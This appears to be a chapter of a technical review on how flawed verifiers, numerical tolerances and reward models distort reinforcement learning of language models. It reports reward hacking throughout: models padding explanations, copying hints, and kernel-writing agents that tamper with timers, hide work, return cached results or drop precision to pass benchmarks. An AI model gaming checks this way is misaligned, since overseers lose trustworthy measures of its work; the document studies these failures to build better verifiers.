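A trigger word is an artificial flaw. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) studied flaws closer to those that designers introduce when they choose something easy to measure. A computer still had to be able to calculate the true reward, so the task used access rules like those that decide whether a software agent may use a tool.

Each set of rules allows or blocks a request based on ten features, such as the user's role and the tool requested. These features have 124,416 possible combinations, few enough for a program to check them all. The program can therefore list every *minimal sufficient reason* for any decision, meaning a set of features that settles the decision and contains nothing unnecessary. The model had to explain a decision by citing the features responsible.

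The true reward is the harmonic mean of precision (P) and recall (R), 2PR/(P + R), with deductions for excessive length or for stating the wrong decision. Precision is the share of cited features that belong to some minimal sufficient reason, and recall is the share of the best-matching reason that the explanation covers. If three features settle the decision and an explanation cites those three plus five irrelevant ones, its precision is 3/8, its recall is 1 and its score is 0.55.

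One flawed verifier checked only whether the features cited in an explanation were enough to settle the decision. Adding irrelevant features to a sufficient set leaves it sufficient, so an explanation citing eight features got full marks. After 150 training steps, a model with 4 billion parameters scored 0.940 on this verifier, while its true reward on new rules had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. The same model trained on the true reward averaged 0.871 over two runs.

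The model had learned to pad its explanations with extra features. The average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in one run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in another. The explanations used fewer words over the same period, so a length check would not have detected the padding. A second verifier, which measured recall but not precision, led to the same behaviour. The proxy score was 0.974, while the true reward was 0.692.

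Another verifier checked only whether the model stated the right decision and ignored its reasons. The model almost always stated the right decision, so every answer in a group usually passed. All advantages were zero in 137 of the 150 steps, as in the four-answer example, and true reward ended at 0.714, about where it began.

Arunkumar and colleagues also looked for a way to anticipate these failures. They wrote test explanations with known true scores, some accurate and some padded or incomplete, and counted how often each verifier preferred the worse of two explanations. The sufficiency check preferred the worse one 20.8% of the time. The decision-only check did so 50.4% of the time, counting ties as half, which is no better than chance. They also noted whether each verifier's scores were too high or too low on average.

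These measurements, together with a short trial run to see how often all the answers in a group got the same reward, predicted the kind of failure. When verifiers ranked explanations badly, scoring them too high led to padding, while scoring them too low, because of random mistakes in reading the citations, weakened learning without giving the model anything to exploit. Verifiers that ranked explanations nearly correctly did little harm even when their scores were wrong. Models trained on a verifier that used an outdated copy of the rules still reached true rewards of 0.875 and 0.840.

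The audit did not predict the size of the damage. The researchers found a formula that fitted their first set of runs only after those runs had finished. When they repeated the experiment with different software and an additional model, training with the sufficiency check again produced lower true reward than training on the exact reward in all ten comparisons. The loss was between 0.02 and 0.10, compared with 0.22 in the first set, and they could not explain the difference.

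### Does training amplify errors or inherit them?

Padding increased during training. But a model's wrong answers may also pass at the end of training because it was already writing them at the start. Researchers disagree about whether models more typically learn such answers during training or start with them.

There is a theoretical case for inheritance. Training often includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, known as the base model. Li and colleagues start from the known result that the best policy under such a penalty is

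π*(y) ∝ π_base(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

where r(y) is the reward for answer y and β is the strength of the penalty. The formula multiplies the probability of every accepted answer by the same factor. Suppose a base model gives the right answer 30% of the time, an accepted wrong answer 10% of the time, and rejected answers the remaining 60%. With a very weak penalty, the best policy gives the right answer 75% of the time and the accepted wrong one 25%. The wrong answer is now more common overall, but it makes up a quarter of accepted answers, just as it did before. Training has filtered out the rejected answers and left the mixture of accepted ones unchanged.

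Zhang's coding experiment is consistent with this. The share of accepted programs that failed the extra tests was 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a difference too small to distinguish from no change. Untrained models already produced the same wrong outputs. Zhang could predict which problems would have the most false acceptances by sampling 16 programs per problem before training (rank correlation 0.80).

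The false acceptances raised the training reward by 8.4 points but did little measurable harm to the model's ability. When Zhang compared models trained on the original tests with models trained on the extra tests, their scores on new problems differed by only 0.2 points. Zhang had committed to this comparison and its margin of error in advance, which makes the result more credible.

The study covers models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, trained for 400 steps in the main experiment. Two of the three models showed no growth in a further experiment with 800 steps, but for one of them the test had about a 63% chance of missing a rise of four percentage points.

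Real training can depart from the filtering formula because a model uses the same parameters for every problem, so an update that makes an answer more likely on one problem can make it more likely on others. Li and colleagues examined this in a model with about 100,000 parameters, trained on 64 single-digit multiplication problems. On each problem, the verifier accepted the right product and one wrong number. They varied how many problems shared the same wrong number without changing the false acceptance rate.

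Before training, about 13% of the probability the model gave to accepted answers was on wrong ones. When every problem had a different accepted wrong number, training reduced this share to 2.5%. When all 64 problems accepted the same wrong number, the share ended at 16% on average, which is not a clear increase given how much the runs varied. With a learning rate three times higher, the share rose by 60 percentage points. When each problem had its own copy of the model, the number of problems sharing the wrong answer no longer affected the result.

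Training makes the model more likely to give a particular wrong number, on other problems too, each time the verifier accepts it, and less likely each time the verifier rejects it. In a simplified calculation, the number becomes more common overall if the share of its uses that are accepted exceeds the model's overall pass rate. The pass rate rises during training, so the same error can become more common early on and less common later.

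This also affects which flaws are worth fixing. Li and colleagues compared two repairs that removed equal numbers of wrongly accepted answers. One removed a wrong number that the verifier accepted for every problem, and the other removed wrong numbers that it accepted only for single problems. Removing the shared number left the model 8 points more accurate at one learning rate and 38 points more accurate at a higher one.

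Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive a more general condition for growth, assuming a verifier that accepts every right answer. Let s_H, s_G and s_N be the directions in which to change the model's parameters to raise the log-probability of accepted wrong answers, right answers and rejected answers fastest. Let q be the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Then q grows exactly when

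(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

The first term is positive if a change that favours right answers over rejected ones favours accepted wrong answers even more. The second term is never negative and increases with q, so errors that are already common tend to become more common. In a simulation where q started at 10%, accuracy improved throughout. When q started at 30%, accuracy improved and then declined, and when q started at 50%, it declined from the start.

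The same researchers produced a much more severe failure in a language model with half a billion parameters. The task was to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint always passed. After training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% of all its answers were correct. The researchers made this easy by supplying the shortcut and first training the model on examples, 30% of which used it. But the verifier's flaw is realistic, because many verifiers check only part of an answer.

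The training record would not have revealed the problem. Moya and colleagues prove this by comparing two situations with the same verifier, one in which every accepted answer is right and one in which some are wrong. The verifier gives the same rewards in both, so the model and its answers change in the same way. No program given only this record can tell the two situations apart. Detecting false acceptances requires outside information about which answers are right, such as Zhang's extra tests.

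The researchers reversed the failure by checking a random quarter of the accepted answers for correctness and using the results to adjust the updates. With this change, 95.2% of the model's answers were correct. Checking every accepted answer raised this to 97.2%.

Li and colleagues suggest that the two sides of the dispute have studied different kinds of error. The bugs that Zhang's tests missed were specific to particular problems, so a program that got past one weak test suite would be no use on the next problem. Writing "python", citing extra features or copying a hint works on almost every problem, and training made these behaviours more common. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has yet measured how widely errors are shared across problems in a full-sized language model and checked whether that predicts which ones become more common. It also doesn't explain why problem-specific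 errors became less common in the multiplication experiment but stayed level in Zhang's.

### What 58 studies have in common

Gupta and Joshi find a similar division in their survey of the wider literature. Random errors mostly slow learning. False acceptances that a model can learn to trigger cause plateaus or collapse, while systematic errors that it cannot trigger reduce accuracy gradually or have a limited effect. The model's abilities before training influence whether it finds an exploitable error.

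The distinction explains why some studies appear to contradict each other. Studies that found imperfect verifiers good enough mostly reversed rewards at random, while a study that found noisy data destructive used the model's own wrong answers as the answer key. Replacing 10% of the key in this way lowered the average score across five mathematics benchmarks by 1.5 points, and replacing all of it lowered the average by 9.8. The survey also warns that most published error rates come from fixed collections of answers, whereas during training the answers change in response to the verifier's verdicts.

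The evidence comes from a narrow range of models and tasks. Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family. Few of the models had more than 32 billion parameters, most of the tasks were mathematical, and several important results rest on a single training run. Other models can behave differently. In one experiment the survey describes, researchers first trained six models on examples that included a little cheating, and only two, both Qwen models, went on to cheat substantially.

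A rising MATH-500 score for Qwen2.5-Math-7B is weak evidence that a flawed verifier did no damage. Training the model with completely random rewards raised its score on that benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. One possible reason is that the model had seen the benchmark before, though researchers still disagree about the cause. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reconstruct the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model.

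## Graders that allow a numerical tolerance

Some verifiers accept any numerical output close enough to a reference, and anyone who reads their code can see how much error they allow. Designers often use them to grade *kernels*, small programs that each perform one operation, such as multiplying two matrices, on a graphics processor (GPU). Language models now write kernels, and benchmarks reward a kernel for speed if its output is close enough to that of a slower reference program.

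### Why correct programs disagree

Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of addition can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

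A GPU adds thousands of numbers by splitting them into groups, adding up the groups in parallel and combining the subtotals. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, attributes the grouping partly to the chip's design and partly to software. On Nvidia's A100, for example, the basic circuit adds eight products at a time to a running total. The software may group the numbers differently after an update or when the GPU handles more requests at once. A few kernels add numbers in whatever order they arrive, so their results can vary even on the same chip. In an example from *Hawkeye* (2026), the same computation yields 0 on one Nvidia GPU and 0.0020 on another.

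A grader that required identical outputs would therefore reject many correct kernels. The usual test accepts an output if every number in it satisfies

|output − reference| ≤ atol + rtol · |reference|

The absolute tolerance, atol, is a fixed amount, and the relative tolerance, rtol, is a fraction of the reference value. If both are 0.01, the test allows an error of up to 10.01 when the reference is 1,000 and up to 0.01 when it is 0.

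The fixed amount is needed because relative errors can be enormous when the correct value is close to zero. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (Agarwal, Garg and Singhal, 2026) describes an early version of its own test that made almost no allowance for this, so three correct kernels appeared wrong by a factor of 100 billion.

### Very small and very large numbers

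A fixed tolerance can accept wrong outputs when all the correct values are small. KernelBench, a widely used benchmark for kernels written by language models, sets both tolerances to 0.0001 for 32-bit numbers and 0.01 for 16-bit numbers. Agarwal and colleagues examined 60 of its problems and found that an output of all zeros passes four of them at the 16-bit setting and two at the 32-bit setting.

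One of these problems is softmax, an operation that turns a row of numbers into positive shares that sum to 1. Each row in this problem has 393,216 entries, so the average correct entry is about 0.0000025. The 16-bit tolerance is about 4,000 times larger. A row of zeros passes, and so does almost any row whose entries all lie between −0.01 and 0.01. The entries of an accepted row can therefore sum to anything from about −3,900 to 3,900 instead of 1.

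Two kernels in the researchers' own results passed this way. One applied softmax to blocks of 1,024 numbers instead of whole rows. Its entries were about 0.001, hundreds of times too large but well within the tolerance, and each row summed to 384. The researchers believed for two days this was their best result. The other kernel filled in only 0.3% of the output and appeared to run 283 times faster than the reference program. They investigated it only because that speed was physically impossible.

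KernelBench's separate check for cheating caught neither kernel, because it searches for calls to existing libraries and these kernels made none. Nobody had trained a model against the benchmark, so the errors arose without optimization pressure. But ranking accepted kernels by speed already selects for this kind of error, because a kernel that skips most of the work is fast, and training on the same score would reinforce it.

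Agarwal and colleagues propose dividing the total error by the size of the correct output. An output of zeros then has an error of 100%, far above their limit of 2%. They also suggest checking known properties of the result, such as whether the rows of a softmax sum to 1. The flaw is easy to introduce by accident. The first draft of their own benchmark included a problem whose largest correct value was 0.0125, barely above the tolerance of 0.01.

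A relative tolerance has the opposite weakness, because it allows larger errors for larger numbers. The mathematics checker that accepts 10,001 for 10,000 would, by the same rule, accept any whole number within 100 of one million. It accepted 16.0% of the off-by-one answers that Xin submitted, with none accepted when the correct answer was below 10,000 and all accepted from 10,000 up.

The other three checkers in the audit rejected all the off-by-one answers. A tolerance is useful for decimal approximations, but a grader can compare whole numbers exactly. Xin did not train a model against the faulty checker, so it is unclear how much damage the flaw would do. In principle, when the answer is a large number, a model could earn full marks by estimating it.

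### Lower precision and false timings

Agents that optimize kernels over many attempts exploit the tolerance more often. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 235 kernel problems from Nvidia. The researchers ran AI agents on the problems in several rounds, letting later agents build on valid solutions from earlier rounds. Their checks flagged 589 submissions (14.5%) for gaming the benchmark. The table lists the four most common exploits.

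| Exploit | Submissions flagged | What it takes advantage of |
|---|---|---|
| Computing in lower precision than required | 259 (6.4%) | Numerical tolerance |
| Replacing the functions that measure time | 134 (3.3%) | Access to the timer |
| Running work where the timer does not record it | 100 (2.5%) | Gaps in the timing |
| Storing a correct result and returning it during timing | 67 (1.6%) | Repeated timing runs |

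Only the first exploit uses the tolerance. In it, the kernel calculates with 16-bit numbers, which is faster, and then converts the result to the required 32-bit format. The usual 16-bit format has 11 significant binary digits and the 32-bit format has 24, so each rounding error can be about 8,000 times larger. The final result may still be within the tolerance.

Replacing the timing functions is tampering, since it changes the verifier. Hiding work or reusing a stored result does not change the timer's code but still produces a false time. A stricter numerical tolerance would not prevent any of these exploits, because the outputs may be accurate.

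It is harder to say when lower precision counts as cheating. Lin and colleagues accept that some problems do not need all 32 bits, and in certain cases they allow 16-bit calculation if the result meets a tight tolerance. They set the tolerance for most problems by running the reference program repeatedly on random inputs, measuring how much error they had to allow, and adding 25%. This bases the tolerance on observed variation, whereas KernelBench applies the same round number to every problem.

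The 6.4% figure counts only exploits that the researchers detected through checks during each run and a language model that read the code. It does not show how often lower precision would have passed if the numerical test had been the only check, or how many cases all the checks missed.

### Errors that no tolerance can excuse

A well-chosen tolerance does not help if the grader tests too few inputs. The standard kernel test uses a handful of random inputs of one fixed size. In *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, Shah and Shrestha (2026) ran a much wider set of checks on 2,638 kernels from a public collection. The collection developers' own system had accepted all of these kernels. The new checks included inputs of other sizes, very large and very small numbers, and five runs on the same input.

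Of these kernels, 62.1% failed at least one check, and 39.5% would have failed at any tolerance, for example because they crashed.

Most of the 39.5% comes from one check, in which Shah and Shrestha inserted infinities and NaNs into the inputs. A NaN ("not a number") is the result of an undefined operation such as 0/0. Of the 1,043 kernels in that 39.5%, 868 returned an ordinary number where the reference program returned a NaN or an infinity. This can do harm, because a NaN often alerts engineers to a fault in a training run. But users may never have expected these kernels to handle such inputs. Without this check, the figure falls to 8.7%.

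Even the 8.7% may be too high, because it includes kernels whose output varied between repetitions. A correct kernel's output can also vary slightly if it adds numbers in whatever order they arrive.

The audit is still good evidence that the threshold is only part of the problem. KernelBench's original test, with a tolerance of 0.01, accepted 1,487 kernels that failed the wider checks. A stricter version, with a tolerance of 0.0001 for 32-bit numbers, still accepted 1,263. Tightening the tolerance therefore removed about 15% of the disagreements. Most of the rest involved inputs or properties that KernelBench does not test. For example, one kernel returned NaN when given the ordinary number 1,000,000.

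Shah and Shrestha also examined 31 disputed kernels by hand. They judged 16 broken outright and 8 wrong only under a stricter tolerance, and excluded 7 as outside the audit's scope. In a second collection from a different system, 43 of 213 accepted kernels failed for reasons other than precision, most of them on inputs of a different size.

Such errors may matter once a kernel is in use. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) inserted generated kernels into working AI software in *RealisticTritonBench*. Only 47.65% of the kernels that had passed all their unit tests preserved the accuracy of the AI model that used them. The study covers just 31 tasks and does not show how many of the failures a tighter tolerance would have caught.

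### Checking a claimed training run

Rounding differences also make it harder to check what someone else's computer did. A company might claim to have trained a model itself, or a service might claim to have used an expensive model when it used a cheap one. An auditor can repeat the computation, but the result will usually differ slightly on other hardware.

*Proof-of-learning*, a method for checking training runs, allows for this with a tolerance. The trainer saves the model's parameters at regular intervals, along with a record of the data and settings. The auditor starts from one saved state, repeats the training up to the next one, and accepts that stretch of training if

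d(W, W′) < δ

Here W is the saved parameters, W′ is the auditor's version, d measures the distance between them, and δ is the threshold. δ must be larger than the differences caused by hardware noise, but much smaller than the distance between two separate training runs.

Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *On the Fundamental Limits of Formally (Dis)Proving Robustness in Proof-of-Learning*, tried to find the best value of δ, which they define as the smallest threshold that still accepts a chosen share of honest training steps, such as 99%. They prove that this threshold exists under mild assumptions. As a ball centred on the average result of an honest step grows, the share of honest results inside it rises smoothly from 0 towards 100%, so some smallest ball must contain 99% of them.

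The proof does not give the size of the ball. Calculating it requires knowing how honest results are distributed, which depends on the model's current parameters, the training settings, and the trainer's hardware and software. Fang and colleagues had no mathematical model of this noise, and they describe constructing an optimal check as an open problem. A single threshold for the whole run must allow for the noisiest step, so it is too loose for the others.

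They also note that distance ignores direction. If a training step changes the parameters only slightly, the auditor's version can be close to the saved one even when the two updates went in different directions. Fang and colleagues prove that making the threshold proportional to the size of the change limits the difference in direction, but the best proportion again depends on the hardware and software.

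Even the optimal threshold would allow some forgery, because results that no honest training produced would also fall within it. False proofs have passed this kind of check.

### Setting limits for each operation

One response is to set a separate tolerance for each operation inside the model. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) does this for services that run models for customers. Anyone can repeat a computation and dispute the result if the difference is too large. The two sides then divide the computation into parts, find the first part on which they disagree, and divide that part again until only one operation remains. They can judge that operation by either of two kinds of limit.

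The first kind comes from the rules of computer arithmetic. If each addition has a relative rounding error of at most u, the error in a sum of n numbers is at most

γ · (|x₁| + |x₂| + … + |xₙ|), where γ = (n − 1)u / (1 − (n − 1)u)

For 32-bit numbers, u is about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so γ is about 0.00024 for a sum of 4,096 numbers. This assumes the worst case, in which all the rounding errors go in the same direction. Errors usually partly cancel, so Yao and colleagues also calculate a limit that should hold at least 99.93% of the time. It replaces γ with roughly 4u√(n − 1), which is about 0.000015 in this example, or 16 times smaller.

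The second kind of limit comes from measurement. Yao and colleagues ran each model on several types of GPU with 50 inputs and set the limits at three times the largest differences they recorded for each operation. For language models, the typical differences between GPUs were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical limits. Normal variation between GPUs therefore does not reach most of the range that the theoretical limits accept.

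To test whether a dishonest service could exploit this extra room, the researchers searched for small changes to a model's internal calculations that stayed within the limits and made the model give a chosen wrong answer. Some wrong answers are easier to produce than others, so they divided the targets into five groups. The table shows the success rate for the most vulnerable group.

| Limit | BERT-large (text classifier) | ResNet-152 (image classifier) | Qwen3-8B (language model) |
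|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 58.6% | 0% | 12.6% |
| Holds at least 99.93% of the time | 0% | 0% | 2.4% |
| Measured | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The measured limits also caused no disputes in 1,000 honest runs. The search made 1,250 attempts on each model under these limits, so its true success rate is probably below about 0.25%. A better search might still succeed, and the limits may not suit types of GPU the researchers did not measure. Applying them requires a panel of independent parties, most of them honest, to repeat the disputed operation.

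### Removing the noise

Cankaya argues that even a narrow tolerance leaves room for abuse that does not change the answer. For example, a dishonest operator could hide messages in tiny numerical differences or run extra computations without reporting them. The alternative is to replicate the computation exactly, so that the auditor needs no tolerance.

GPU results are easier to reproduce than their apparent randomness suggests. Cankaya ran language models repeatedly with the same type of GPU, software, number format, division of work between chips, and number of requests processed together. The results agreed in every bit, except when a few kernels added numbers in whatever order they arrived. Most of the apparent noise therefore comes from conditions that the auditor doesn't know but the operator can record. Only the number of requests processed together changes while the system is running,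 so the operator needs to record just one extra whole number each time the model runs.

The auditor does not need the same type of GPU either. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that reproduces the rounding of several Nvidia GPUs. It matched every bit of a full pass through a language model with 4 billion parameters.

Training involves many more steps, and a small difference at one step affects all the later ones. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a complete initial training run for a language model in which every operation gives identical results on different hardware. The developers published the data, the code and a hash (a short fingerprint) for each step. Anyone can repeat a step on a consumer GPU or an ordinary processor and check that the hashes match. Making the results identical slowed the main matrix multiplications to several times slower than in a standard system.

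Exact replication is possible here because both sides agree in advance on which computation to run. A kernel benchmark usually cannot require it, because a faster kernel often adds numbers in a different order from the reference program, which can change the rounding. Operations that only copy data are exceptions because they involve no rounding. The fastest kernel that Agarwal and colleagues found for recommendation systems combined eight table lookups into one step. It ran almost seven times faster than the best alternative they tested, and its output matched the reference exactly.

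## Reward models

Summaries and advice have no reference output to be compared with, so developers often train a *reward model* to score them. They have a language model write two answers to the same prompt, ask a person which is better, and repeat this for thousands of prompts. The reward model is usually a language model whose last layer outputs a single score instead of the next word.

Training relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for turning paired comparisons into scores. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

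P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Scores of 3 and 1 give an 88% probability that a person chooses the higher-scored response, and so do scores of 13 and 11, because only the difference matters. Training adjusts the reward model to maximize the probability it gives to the choices people made.

If two answers differ only in something people don't care about, such as "so" instead of "therefore", people will choose each about half the time. The formula fits that pattern only if the two scores are equal, so a reward model with unlimited data would learn to ignore the difference. With limited data, it also learns from features that merely accompany good answers. If informative answers tend to be longer, for example, it may start to reward length.

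A reward model gives a score and has no threshold, so strictly it has no acceptance margin. The term applies by analogy to changes in true quality that the score doesn't reflect and changes in form that it wrongly rewards. Even tiny faults of this kind can matter in training. Suppose four answers are equally good, but two contain a phrase that adds 0.01 to the score. The group-relative advantage is each score minus the group mean, divided by the standard deviation, which here is 0.005. The answers with the phrase therefore get +1 and the others get −1, the same advantages as if two answers were right and two were wrong.

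### The overoptimization curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far one can optimize against a reward model before the answers get worse. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. In each of 100,000 pairs of answers, they labelled the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimized language models against these smaller models and used the gold score as the true reward.

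They measured the amount of optimization by the *KL divergence* from the starting model. This is the average, over the optimized model's answers, of the natural logarithm of how many times more probable each answer has become. If a model now always gives an answer that it used to give one time in 20, the divergence is log 20, or about 3. For best-of-N selection it is log N − (N − 1)/N. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in true reward was

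best-of-N selection: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The researchers fitted α and β separately for each method. Roughly, α describes how fast the true reward rises at first, and β how strongly the reward model's errors pull it back down.

If α is 1 and β is 0.25 in best-of-N selection, the slope of the curve, α − 2βd, reaches zero at d = α/(2β) = 2, where the gain is 1. The KL divergence is then 4, which corresponds to drawing about 147 answers. With 60,000 draws, d is 3.16 and the gain falls to 0.66. With 24 million draws, the gain would disappear, even though the winning answer would have a higher proxy reward than with fewer draws. In reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1).

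Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data from up to 1,000 draws, then confirmed that it held for up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimization. More training data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

The curves fall after the peak, which random noise alone would not normally cause. If the proxy reward were the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, each extra point of proxy reward would still bring half a point of true reward on average. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to the reward model scoring answers less reliably when they differ from its training data. Pass-or-fail verifiers showed a similar contrast between random and systematic errors.

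Because the synthetic design uses a gold model in place of human judges, the experiments do not capture cases where people choose an answer that only appears to serve their purpose. The gold and proxy models also shared an architecture and may have made some of the same mistakes, which the gold score would not reveal. The researchers warned that the curves might fail for models that can deliberately manipulate a reward model, which theirs could not do.

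### What later work has changed

The rise and fall has appeared in many later experiments. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train a policy on ranked pairs without a separate reward model. Correcting for the length of answers did not remove the decline. In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) trained a policy against an ordinary 1.1-billion-parameter reward model. The gold score rose early and then collapsed, while the proxy score kept rising overall.

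Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the curves depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. In their simplified theory, the true rewards of different answers are independent and normally distributed, so M comparisons provide information about at most 2M answers. The best of n draws from a normal distribution lies roughly √(2 log n) standard deviations above the average, so the possible gain grows only with √(log M). A limit K on the KL divergence also caps the gain at √(2K) standard deviations. The smaller of the two caps applies, which suggests that developers should let K grow with log M.

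In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, explained 99.2% of the variation in peak true reward for the smallest reward model. Plain log M explained nearly as much, 99.0%, though the square root fitted better for larger reward models. Under either rule, the gain grows slowly with more data. If it were exactly proportional to √(log M), going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only about 25%. The experiments selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model, so the rule may not hold for a policy in training, which can learn to write answers that its starting model almost never produced.

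*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a reward model's accuracy drops on unfamiliar answers. The study collected answers that policies wrote during training and counted an answer as unfamiliar if it contained a word that was practically impossible at that point, judging by the reward model's training data. The reward model agreed with the gold model on 75.91% of comparisons involving familiar answers but only 58.10% of those involving unfamiliar ones. Guessing would achieve 50%. Unfamiliar answers became more common as training continued.

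This may be one reason accuracy on a fixed test is a poor guide to training. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, 2026) trained language models to judge which of two stories was better. At every size, judges that wrote out their reasoning first were more accurate on fixed pairs than judges that answered immediately. But when the researchers used the judges to train story-writing models, the judges that answered immediately gave the better peak result in seven of eight matched comparisons. With judges of 4 billion parameters, the story-writing model trained by the reasoning judge peaked at a rating of 803 and fell to 501, while the one trained by the judge that answered immediately peaked at 961.

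The two kinds of judge also had different training methods, so the reasoning may not be the cause. The reference judge that rated the stories also answered immediately, which might have favoured judges of the same kind. A small follow-up with another judge was inconclusive. Still, the most accurate reward model on a fixed test was often not the best one to train against.

### Separating content from form

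Researchers can test for the two faults separately. The score should stay the same when they change only the wording, and it should fall when they damage the content but keep the form.

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, ran both tests on *process reward models*, which score each step of a solution to a mathematics problem. Two models with 7 billion parameters, one from Skywork and one from the Qwen family, did well on the first test, in which rephrasing ordinary solutions lowered the scores they gave by only 0.01 to 0.02 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the second test, adding an unfounded assumption to a solution lowered the average score by 0.78 with the Qwen model but only 0.15 with the Skywork model.

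The researchers then trained a small policy on competition problems, using a process reward model as the only source of reward. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork model, the reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 3–4%. To find out what the policy had learned, they rephrased its solutions to new problems and scored them again.

| Solutions | Average reward |
|---|---|
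| From the policy before training | 0.246 |
| From the trained policy | 0.641 |
| From the trained policy, rephrased | 0.472 |

Training had added 0.395 to the reward. Rephrasing removed 0.169, so 43% of the gain depended on wording. The other 57% survived rephrasing, but accuracy was so low that this remaining gain can hardly reflect correct mathematics. Tiwari and colleagues describe the solutions as elaborate but flawed.

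Larger reward models gave the good results on ordinary solutions, but training against the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model led to an even worse failure. The policy learned to write a single sentence saying that it would solve the problem step by step, and then stop. Its reward reached 1.0 and its accuracy fell to 0%. This reward model scores a solution by its worst step, and a solution that makes no mathematical claims contains no wrong step. Rephrasing ordinary solutions could not have exposed this fault. Gupta and Joshi list another failure of this type, in which training on a process reward model cut a policy's score on school mathematics problems from 71.11% to 31.16%.

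Tiwari and colleagues also searched for strings of words that raise the score of a flawed solution. A string of 100 tokens (words or parts of words) raised the smaller Skywork model's average score on eight new problems from 0.305 to 0.924. Such strings were typically full of connectives such as "therefore" and "thus". The same search barely affected the larger Skywork model and failed against the Qwen model, so resistance to this attack did not predict safety in training either.

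Other stress tests keep the meaning fixed but change different parts of the input. *Reward Auditor* (2025) adds quotation marks, stray spaces, or a random username or web link to the user's request. *EST-PRM* (2026) modifies a solution without changing its final answer or correctness, and treats any rise in score as inflation. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) rewords the goal given to a robot and counts how often the same recorded movement scores as a failure under one wording and a success under another.

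Some reward models pass such tests. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), their preferences persisted after a language model reworded every answer. Classifiers that used only style distinguished good answers from bad ones with at most 65% accuracy, so style alone could not explain the preferences. But nobody had optimized these answers against a reward model, and Tiwari and colleagues' results suggest that optimized answers are a harder test.

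*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 1,203 pairs, each with a good answer and one that has flawed content but similar length and structure. Eight reward models preferred the good answer in 67.5% to 84.1% of the test pairs. Some did much worse on particular flaws. When the flawed answer left out necessary caveats, one model preferred the good answer only 21% of the time.

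### Repairing a single reward model

Liu and colleagues also propose a repair that needs no retraining. A reward model's last layer computes the score as a weighted sum of internal features, r = w · h, where h is the list of features and w the list of weights. They take pairs in which the reward model preferred the flawed answer and average the difference in h between the flawed and good answers. This gives a direction v for each kind of flaw, scaled to length 1. They then reduce the weight along that direction. For a single flaw, the new weights are

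w′ = w − a(w · v)v

where a is the strength of the edit. If w is (3, 4), v is (0, 1) and a is 1, the new weights are (3, 0), and the second feature no longer affects the score.

On the flaws that Liu and colleagues targeted, the share of pairs in which the reward models preferred the good answer rose by an average of 21.1 percentage points according to the paper's summary and 24.0 according to its results table. On a separate benchmark, the rise was 2.4 points according to the summary and 5.3 according to the table, about half of which comes from one model. Three of the eight models became slightly worse at detecting flaws that the edit did not target. Liu and colleagues did not train a policy against the edited models. Given what Raychev and colleagues found, better accuracy on fixed pairs is only weak evidence that such training would improve.

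*reWordBench* (2025) trains the reward model with an added penalty for giving an answer and its paraphrase different scores. The penalty also made scores more stable under kinds of rewriting not included in the training. It addresses unwanted sensitivity to form, but the model can still give all paraphrases of a wrong answer the same high score.

Fu and Xue train several versions of certain layers in a reward model and average them into a single model. This model substitutes for a group of reward models and takes fewer resources to run. The gold score still declined after its peak, but it stayed well above the score obtained with an ordinary reward model. However, the ordinary model was a weak baseline. On one test of helpfulness, its accuracy was 44.6%, which is worse than guessing, while the averaged model's was 57.6%.

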